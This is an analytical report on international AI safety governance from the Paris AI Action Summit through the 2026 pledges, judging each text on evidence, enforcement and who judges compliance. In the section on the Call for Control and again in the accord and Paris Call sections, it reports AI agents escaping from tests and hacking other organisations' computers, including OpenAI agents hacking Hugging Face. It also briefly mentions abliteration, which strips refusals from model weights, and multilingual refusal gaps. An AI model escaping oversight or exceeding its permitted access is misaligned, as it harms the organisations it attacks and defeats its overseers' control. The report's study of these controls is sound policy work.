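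Pouget's example was an American executive order that required providers of computing power to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models. The US government justified the rule by citing the risks of those models. The French commission saw the rule as an attempt to slow foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and strengthen American dominance.

France also had its own interests at stake. It had nearly sunk the EU's AI Act by trying to weaken the restrictions on powerful models, and it had Mistral to protect. Pouget warned that France would need to convince other countries that its concerns were genuine and did not simply serve its own would-be champions. Macron and Bouverot were open about the national aim. In the press kit, Macron called the future of AI a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence", and Bouverot told the MPs that a clear economic goal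 was to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

Pouget sympathized with the French message and thought many countries feared missing out on AI more than they feared AI itself. But he thought France had to do more than deny the British and American account of the risks. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration and was subject to the AI Act, which covers misuse and loss of control, so it needed to say how it would deal with those dangers. In July 2024 it had no such plan, and one would have to appear in the trust track.

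### The five tracks

The organisers divided the preparation into five tracks, each under its own envoy. More than 700 officials, researchers, company staff and campaigners joined the working groups, which met from the summer of 2024. A steering committee of outside experts and representatives from about 40 countries and international institutions gave them general direction. India co-chaired the summit and the governance group.

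| Track | Envoy | Main plans in the press kit |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform to support open data, open models and other shared tools |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to track the effects of AI on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | AI in more languages and sectors, and respect for copyright |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Open safety tools, common standards, and a review of companies' existing commitments |
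| Global governance | Henri Verdier | A survey of existing initiatives and better coordination between them |

Public interest AI had the most developed project. Tisné's group had more than 200 members and planned an "incubator" for datasets, models and other building blocks that any state or organisation could reuse. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the summit's three official objectives as wide access to independent, safe and reliable AI, less environmental damage, and effective and inclusive global governance. Safety appears as a quality of the AI that people should have access to, and limiting the risks of frontier models is not a separate objective.

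The trust track covered what remained of the Bletchley and Seoul agenda. Its organisers thought that Bletchley had begun to build a scientific consensus on risk, and that the next step was to develop open technical tools and common standards. They expected results on AI and cybersecurity, on manipulated information, and on identifying and controlling serious risks from malicious use. They gave the Seoul commitments one sentence, describing the summit as "an opportunity to take stock" of what the leading companies had promised on safety and security. They did not explain who would do this, what criteria they would use or whether the results would be public. Without those details, a company could have satisfied the review by attending and describing its own work.

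Verdier's governance group came closer to the problem of enforcement. The organisers observed that accountability for AI companies was strict in the commitments demanded of them but very loose in practice, because of "the lack of competent control institutions". This describes the weakness of the Seoul pledges as well as any critic did. The group planned to survey the needs, actors and principles of AI governance with 70 partners and to coordinate existing efforts, rather than create a control institution. It would start with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum that France had helped to found in 2020.

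The organisers cared more about who took part. By their count, seven countries belonged to all the main international AI initiatives, while 119 belonged to none. Including those 119 was a worthwhile aim, but it provided no way to check whether a company in California was following its own framework.

### What outsiders asked for

In September 2024 the French government and its partners invited experts to comment on the agenda. Several groups sent or published proposals in the following months, and the most useful dealt with gaps in the French plans.

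In January 2025, five GovAI researchers largely agreed with Bouverot about new promises. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues argued that "simply locking in previous commitments" might matter more than strengthening them. A new administration was taking office in Washington and China had stayed out of the Seoul texts, so pushing for too much too soon could drive one or both away. They wanted the summits to become the main place for tracking the Seoul commitments, where companies would regularly report on their frameworks to governments and the public. Signatories had already done something similar in November 2024, when they shared updates at a conference that GovAI ran with the British safety institute.

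They also hoped that large Chinese companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would join, but none of the three had signed when the summit opened. Regular reporting would have let others see the evidence, but no one would have been responsible for judging it, and the researchers proposed no penalty for a company that had nothing to report.

Bello (2024), the Future of Life Institute's lead for the summit, went further in *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. She asked the hosts to collect the companies' frameworks well ahead of time and publish them for scrutiny. If they had, the public would have known before the summit which companies had not produced one. She also wanted the hosts to persuade the leading companies to accept independent checks on their systems. Finally, she suggested a route into law for the Seoul commitments that required no new treaty. France could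 press for them to be included in the code of practice the EU was drafting under the AI Act, and then encourage countries outside the EU to legislate as well.

Bello's boldest request was for "red lines", limits that no developer may cross. She wanted them to cover five dangers: models that copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, help to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive people. She wrote that experts from China and the West had broadly agreed on these. Even with that agreement, someone would still have had to define terms such as "power seeking" precisely enough to test for them.

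The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focused on verification, meaning any process that gives one party good reason to believe that another is keeping a rule. In *Guidance for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris*, Depp, Egan and colleagues (2024) argued that without verification, states have less reason to cooperate or follow through on their commitments. A government that slows its own developers needs to know that its rivals are doing the same.

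To check how a company trained a model, an inspector might want to see its computers, data and code, which are also its most valuable secrets. Depp and colleagues therefore called for research into technical methods that could confirm particular facts, such as how a developer had used its computing power, without exposing the rest. They also proposed that governments agree on thresholds of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need closer examination. People can agree on a threshold in advance even if they disagree about what future models will be able to do, and most developers would fall below it and avoid the extra scrutiny.

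They advised the hosts not to spend the summit negotiating a single consensus statement, which they called a trap, and to have each state agree instead to specific actions that others could verify. France also wanted "concrete actions", but it planned projects such as a foundation and a coalition, not verifiable actions by individual states. The plans for the trust track included no independent verification, compute thresholds or red lines, and the hosts went ahead with a consensus statement.

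### Safety in the final programme

The official programme gave safety even less room than the tracks had suggested. The consultancy DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) reports that the organisers removed panels on AI safety at the last minute, although safety was one of the five themes, and moved a panel on the International AI Safety Report to a side event. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, another prominent computer scientist, warned of existential risks at events around the summit. GovAI's researchers had expected the hosts to present the report in Paris and had wanted governments to commit to continuing it.

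## What did the Paris summit produce, and why no binding rules?

The Paris summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, ended with a declaration that China signed and the United States and Britain did not. No company or government took on a binding duty there. This was much as the hosts intended, since France had never planned a treaty. But governments and companies had promised several pieces of safety work by then, and delivered only some of them.

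### What was due in Paris

| Due by the summit | What arrived | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks from the Seoul signatories | Ten of the original sixteen had published something | Twelve of the twenty signatories by December 2025 |
| Government proposals on shared risk thresholds | A two-hour session of experts | No agreed set of thresholds |
| The first full International AI Safety Report | The report, in January 2025 | A second edition in February 2026 |
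| Joint work by the safety institutes | A test of how to evaluate models in different languages | A joint test of AI agents, and guidance on automated testing |

The hosts did little to embarrass the companies that were late. According to CSIS, even the firms that had kept their promise did not present their frameworks at the summit and used the stage to show off new products. The organisers had planned a review, but Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the official programme left out any follow-up on the frameworks. Some presentations did take place in hotels around Paris, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a RUSI commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk. RUSI publishes such commentaries as their authors' own views.

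### The shared risk thresholds

The closest the Paris summit came to the proposals that ministers had planned at Seoul was a session on 7 February, at a scientific conference attached to the summit. The British safety institute ran it with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the OECD's nuclear agency and research groups, but no ministers.

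The session covered whether AI could follow industries that already use risk thresholds. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, wants the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year would then expect such a failure about once in ten years. Participants pointed out that frontier models are new, keep changing, have many uses and have few past incidents to count. Others replied, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, that nuclear power was also new when its industry began discussing thresholds.

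Even a government that had settled on an acceptable level of risk would have trouble applying it to a model. If, say, it would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance each year of an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands, it would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many would fail without help, and how much the model would improve their chances before it could set a limit on what the model can do. Developers do this modelling in different ways, which participants thought was one reason developers' approaches to thresholds differ. The organisers ended with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

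Experts already agreed on more than the ministers' silence suggests. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 experts, out of 379 invited, on up to 98 statements in autumn 2024, and an OECD official presented it at the Paris session. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Most also wanted companies to disclose publicly when a model exceeded a threshold. They were divided over the role of training compute, how to justify a particular threshold, and what a company should do after a breach besides disclosing it.

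Many of the experts invited to take the survey belonged to the OECD's network, and Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Still, ministers could have proposed the measures that had wide support, such as a duty to report breaches, and left the numbers for later. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* had asked for something even more modest, a commitment by each participating country to help develop standard thresholds, but the governments in Paris did not make one.

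### The scientific report and the safety institutes

The scientific report was a success. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated the roughly 100 experts who contributed, according to the UK Government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. Comments from industry and civil society were considered, but the UK Government states that neither companies nor governments influenced the content.

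The hosts gave the International AI Safety Report a poor reception. Its panel was moved to a side event, banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the final declaration does not mention the report. At Seoul, ministers had resolved to work together on future editions, and they have kept that promise so far. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, with more than 100 contributors and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

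Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom also led the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in a joint exercise on evaluating models in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented the work in Paris. The members wanted to know whether results changed with the language, and how well AI graders did compared with human ones. Language matters for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

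The next exercise was about agents, AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission. In July 2026, the network published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* under its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

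The United States stayed in the network. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the group. The US government seems to have found shared testing methods much easier to accept than shared political statements. But the methods are useful only if someone applies them to a company's model and acts on the results, and the network cannot make any company submit a model for testing.

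### The Paris Statement

The first list of signatories, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, has 60 names: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64. The signatories agreed six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
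- innovation, without concentrating the market in a few firms
- uses of AI that are good for jobs and growth
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- better international coordination of governance

Safety is one of seven qualities listed in the second priority. The actions that follow are the launch of a platform for public interest AI, work on AI's energy use (including an observatory with the International Energy Agency), and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

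The signatories covered the earlier summits in a single sentence, praising Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and adding, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Leaders had used the same diplomatic verb, "note", at Seoul. The signatories then undertook to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons, loss of control, thresholds or the safety institutes.

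Of the 27 countries whose ministers had named specific severe risks at Seoul, 21 were on the first list of signatories in Paris, accepting a declaration that contained none of that language. The declaration is also almost impossible to breach, since a government could do nothing about frontier AI and still comply.

China did not sign on to the governments' texts at Seoul, but in Paris it joined other governments in praising the Seoul summit and noting the companies' commitments. This small step brought China back into the summits' joint declarations.

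### Why the United States and Britain refused

The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Press and think-tank accounts mention objections to the text's language on inclusivity and diversity, its emphasis on multilateral cooperation, and its environmental passages. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the *Times* that Washington had insisted on no references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but covers energy and sustainability and refers to resolutions of the UN General Assembly. If the report is right, the text met one of Washington's three conditions, but the United States still refused to sign.

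Vice President JD Vance set out the American position in his speech on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. His four points, as excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025), were that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", that AI must stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would use AI to create jobs. He told the delegates he hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in their discussions.

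In remarks quoted in The Post Millennial's *JD Vance lays out plan for American AI dominance at Paris summit*, Vance argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". This argument has some force against broad laws such as the EU's privacy regulation, which he also criticised, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than start-ups can. It has much less force against rules for frontier models. Few companies can afford to train one, so a rule that applied only above a high threshold of compute or capability would fall mainly on the incumbents.

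Britain objected that the Statement was too weak. The government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, gave the same explanation five months later. She added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit and still intended to legislate on AI.

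Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied it, saying "This isn't about the US", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain's stated criticism is accurate, since the Statement is vague on governance and barely addresses security. But the public evidence does not settle whether that criticism was the motive for refusing to sign.

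Britain and the United States had conflicting reasons for refusing to sign. A tougher passage on security and governance might have persuaded Britain, but it would probably have given the United States more to object to.

### A foundation and €109 billion

The planned foundation for public interest AI took the name Current AI. Its work covers open data and models, computing power, training, and tools for auditing AI systems. It has no authority over any developer, so it could support enforcement only by helping outsiders get better tools.

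The day before the summit opened, President Macron announced €109 billion for AI infrastructure in France, more than forty times the €2.5 billion planned for the foundation. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) describes this as private investment, so the French state had not agreed to spend the money itself. At the summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised €50 billion on top of a €150 billion pledge from European companies and investors.

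Macron joked about France's advantage in nuclear power. Donald Trump had promised to "drill, baby, drill" for oil, and Macron answered that in France "we just 'plug baby, plug!'" The headline figures were themselves voluntary pledges, spread over several years.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The result closest to a check on companies came from the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct of 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how organisations applied the code. The OECD opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

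A company that takes part fills in a standard questionnaire, which the OECD publishes in full. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* groups the questions under seven headings:

1. how the company identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
3. what it tells the public about its systems
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how it marks AI-generated content
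6. what it invests in safety research
7. what it does to advance human and global interests

Companies must answer every question and report again at least once a year. The reports are therefore easier to compare than the safety frameworks, which each company structured for itself.

The OECD had published 60 reports by 19 November 2026, 25 from the first year and 35 from the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years, Amazon filed in 2025, and Cohere filed in 2026. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) lists Google among the first year's participants. Mistral has not reported, although France hosted the launch. No Chinese developer has reported either, but the scheme is open only to organisations in eligible jurisdictions.

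Many of the others are far from the frontier of AI development, including the Paris transport operator RATP, several small consultancies and a South Korean preparatory school. In May, the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire to attract smaller firms and businesses that use AI without developing it.

The scheme is not an enforcement mechanism, and the OECD does not present it as one. OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The only penalty the document names is removal from a web page of participants. A company can be removed for giving false information or acting against its own report, but someone else would first have to discover this.

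Even the annual deadline seems loose. SoftBank and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks reported in April 2025, and neither had a newer report on the list by 19 November 2026. The scheme does fairly well on the evidence part of the four-part test but badly on who judges. It might still be useful later, because a regulator with inspection powers could compare a company's published answers with its internal records.

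### Why there were no binding rules

The hosts' priorities best explain the lack of safety content. Anne Bouverot had ruled out new commitments on testing months before the American election. In his speech on 10 February, Macron described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. He also told the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward", but the EU already had its AI Act, and he was not proposing a global version of it.

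Trump took office on 20 January 2025, late in the preparations, and the draft declaration that leaked was dated 30 January. According to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the final text was identical to that draft, so frontier risk had been left out before Vance arrived. French officials may have softened the text in advance to please the new administration, but if so they left in the language it reportedly disliked most. The change of administration matters more for what could have followed the summit, because after Vance's speech any treaty would probably not have included the United States, home to most of the leading developers.

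CSIS suggests that the size of the summit made consensus much harder. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, compared with about 30 countries at Bletchley. Size is a plausible explanation for the vague wording, since a text that 60 signatories accept is unlikely to contain much that any of them would find burdensome. But the two most important refusals to sign came from countries that had attended Bletchley, so a shorter guest list would not have prevented them.

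Competition for investment gave every government a reason to sound welcoming to AI companies. Weeks before the summit, OpenAI had announced Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure project, and Campos and Touzet describe the French and European announcements as part of an international investment race. A host seeking money from AI companies would not propose new duties for them that week. Investors promised France €109 billion even though the AI Act was already law, so existing regulation had evidently not driven them away, but no one knows how much more they would have offered without it.

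None of these four explanations accounts for the lack of *binding* rules, because Bletchley and Seoul produced none either, despite having hosts who cared about frontier risk, a cooperative American government, far fewer guests and no investment fair. A treaty normally needs negotiators with a mandate, successive drafts and ratification by each state, and none of the three summits had set up such a process. With a different host and a different American president, Paris might well have produced proposals on thresholds and a stronger declaration, but probably still not binding rules.

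### The case against the summit and for it

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted "greater focus and urgency" given the speed of progress. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was so vague and unambitious. Stuart Russell had called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just giving it a lower priority.

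The best defence of Paris is that it involved far more of the world than Seoul, where only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* credits the hosts with bringing in the "Majority World", the countries outside the rich West where most people live, though it wanted future declarations to be more specific about those countries' problems. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months to prepare for the summit by mapping what AI governance needed. A foundation that pays for open data and tools may also help a country with no AI industry more than Californian companies' promises about risk thresholds.

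This defence is a good answer to the charge that the summit was empty, but it does not address the critics' main complaint. Ministers had set themselves a deadline for a task on severe risks, and the hosts could have heard a progress report without giving up the foundation or turning away any country. Wider participation also does not explain why the hosts pushed the scientific report out of the main programme.

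The critics disagreed about what to do next. Campos and Touzet suggested splitting later summits into two tracks, one for frontier risk and one for the benefits of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that steering the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake. He preferred a separate process limited to the security of the most advanced models, partly because the US government might find narrow rules less threatening than broad ones. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end.

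## Do the pledges made since Paris repair the earlier faults?

The summits continued after Paris, and governments and companies also began making pledges outside them. Four texts from 2026 repair some of the earlier faults, mainly by giving outsiders a role in judging the companies. But none sets a measurable limit on risk or a penalty for exceeding one.

The table puts each text to the four-part test.

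| Text | What counts as keeping it | Evidence | Judge | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February | Nothing specific | None specified | Nobody | Nothing |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Companies test models before release; governments "explore" a new institution | Independent evaluations and shared incident reports | Independent evaluators, and perhaps one day the institution | Nothing |
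| White House accord, 29 September | Having four layers of control | Reports to a committee of the company's board | The board committee and an auditor, with no rule on who picks the auditor | Nothing beyond criticism |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Meeting standards that national authorities set or recognise | Non-sensitive test results in a common format | National authorities and independent evaluators | Whatever national law already provides |

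### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, and 88 countries and international organisations, many more than had signed in Paris, endorsed its declaration. They stressed the importance of secure AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", in a passage that MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, quoted. They also mentioned "appropriate policy frameworks", without specifying any.

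Several participants at Bletchley had expected voluntary commitments to become law eventually, whereas the governments in New Delhi praised voluntary measures in their own right. Nobody can break a promise to regard something as important, so a judge could not enforce the New Delhi passage.

MeriTalk points out that this approach suited the Trump administration. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the summit that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector. Sector-by-sector rules leave out people who misuse general chatbots, as does Anne Bouverot's similar idea from before the Paris summit.

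### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI systems had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower AI development.

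On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the United Nations General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Finnish president's office counted 22 signatories from 20 countries (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The other countries included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

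According to the extracts in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and wanted qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. They did not ask for a slowdown. These requests are firmer than the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide when outside testing was appropriate. But only governments can make testing mandatory, because a company can always drop a rule it sets for itself, and the leaders did not promise to legislate.

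The countries behind the Call for Control also have limited power to legislate for the leading developers. Only three of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul have their headquarters in these countries: Cohere in Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list at the launch. Governments can still set conditions for models sold in their own markets, as the European Union already does.

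The most ambitious request was for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Suppose one of its thresholds was the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The institution would write a standard test, and inspectors would confirm that each developer had run it properly. If a model passed, the member states would meet to decide what to do.

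Such a body would supply a definition, evidence and a judge, which no summit had provided. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, so the states would still have to agree on a response. This is a long way off, because the leaders proposed no thresholds and asked states only to "explore" the idea, which a government could reasonably claim to have done by sending an official to one workshop.

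Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, disagreed with the leaders' approach. In the Swiss news report *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch), he argued that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the American government could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expected irresponsible conduct to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

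He is probably right about the speed. His remedy fits the hacking incidents best, since breaking into another organisation's computers is already illegal. Even there, prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is hard when an AI system leaves a test on its own. The remedy is less suited to dangers that no existing law covers, such as training a model that could help make a biological weapon. Governments could enforce their current laws while negotiating new ones.

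President Trump had no interest in such an institution, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

### The White House accord

A week later, Trump presented an American alternative. On 29 September he and six company leaders signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which he posted on his social media site. The six were Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA.

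The accord describes four layers of control, which NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) sets out:

- **Internal controls** that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- **An internal team** that makes sure these controls work.
- **An independent external auditor** that assesses the controls.
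- **An independent committee of the board** that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Large companies oversee their accounts in much the same way. To catch an escape like the one at OpenAI, the internal controls would include software that detects an agent connecting to a computer outside its test. The internal team would check the software, perhaps by simulating an escape. The auditor would examine both the software and the team's checks, and the board committee would make managers fix any failures.

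These are sensible arrangements, and an external auditor is more than any company promised at Seoul. But the reports go to the company's own board, so outsiders might learn of a failure only if the company told them. NDTV Profit also notes that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. If the company picks the auditor and sets the standards, an audit can show only that the company followed its own rules. In financial auditing, people outside the company write the accounting rules, and the law punishes companies that publish false accounts.

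Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He said he would name someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). Since the accord includes no means of enforcement, such a committee could criticise a company but would need new powers to do anything more. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, called the accord a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

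A constitution binds a government because courts can strike down its actions. "Morally binding" means that a company would be wrong to ignore the accord, which was already true of the Seoul commitments.

The accord's wording would be a problem even if a court could hear a case. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, counts 308 words in the accord and finds "should" throughout. If a signatory had written that it *will* appoint an external auditor by 31 March, anyone could check on 1 April whether it had kept its word. A signatory that agreed only that companies *should* have auditors can go without one and still sincerely agree. "Believe" is weaker still, because a company that says it believes in strong controls is reporting an opinion, and an outsider could prove the statement false only by showing that the company never held that opinion.

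The American government has long made firmer agreements with companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. It can approve a purchase if the buyer accepts conditions, such as keeping customers' data in the country. By law, the committee must first consider whether it can monitor and enforce the terms and verify that the buyer is complying. The White House accord would fail such a review because its terms are too vague to verify and nobody has the power to enforce them.

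The companies gave up very little. According to AI Central, every frontier developer that signed already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. Amodei had publicly asked for more than the accord contains, including a slowdown and outside evaluators working inside the companies. After the meeting he said that "the mechanism, how we address those risks, is still under discussion", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought this better than companies assessing only themselves. Inspection by rivals would be better, but the four layers do not include it. At most, the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices.

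Internal controls can still stop a release. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI said it was holding back its planned Astra 6.1 model because the model had not met safety standards in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision without the accord and by its own standards, and nothing in the accord would have stopped it from releasing the model.

The accord's most useful line may be the signatories' statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". The Biden White House had called its own voluntary commitments a bridge to government action, and this could be another. AI Central takes the less charitable view that the six companies have drafted rules they already meet, which would fall hardest on smaller rivals without audit teams. That objection, like JD Vance's complaint in Paris that regulation favours incumbents, has little force against a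 law limited to frontier developers. The stronger worry is that the accord sets no standard for auditors, and a legislature might copy that omission into law.

### The Paris Call

President Macron brought governments, companies and researchers together again on 9 November 2026, partly by video. The US Treasury secretary took part, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Call shares only its city and host with the Paris Statement of February 2025, and it covers almost everything the Statement left out.

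#### Who signed

The official lists of signatories differ. The one published on the day, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil society organisations also signed, including SaferAI, which had scored the companies' safety frameworks, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation.

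The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), published a day later, lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. All three governments had taken part in the meeting, and the Canadian page describes its list as still being updated, so they probably signed after the first list appeared.

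The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA or any Chinese developer. Only five of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul are among the signatories, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed, a few months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

#### Commitments on evaluation

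Governments, researchers and developers pledged to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

This would partly repair the lack of evidence, since readers could compare different companies' models directly. The word "non-sensitive" limits the benefit, because it probably excludes tests of whether models can help with biological weapons. The signatories also haven't decided what the repository will contain. They wrote only that it "could" include such things as testing protocols and stress-test results.

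#### Commitments on responsibility

The strongest sentence in the text commits signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". Those authorities are to oversee compliance, with independent evaluation by third parties. No earlier summit text assigned this oversight to anyone.

The sentence makes a difference only where an authority has recognised a standard that no law requires. For example, if the British government formally endorsed a particular test for hacking ability, the signatory companies would have promised to meet it even though Britain has no law on frontier models, but a company that refused would still face only embarrassment. The sentence adds nothing where standards are already binding, as the EU's are in Finland, France and the Netherlands, or where no authority has set or recognised any.

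Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". The companies at Seoul had promised nothing specific about internal use, and that omission became much harder to ignore after models escaped from tests inside the companies.

But the developers did not say when they would use the off switch, so a company could satisfy the Paris Call by building one and never using it. The Seoul commitments at least had a trigger, the company's own threshold. The promise also does not cover models that people have already downloaded. The developers only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique for altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

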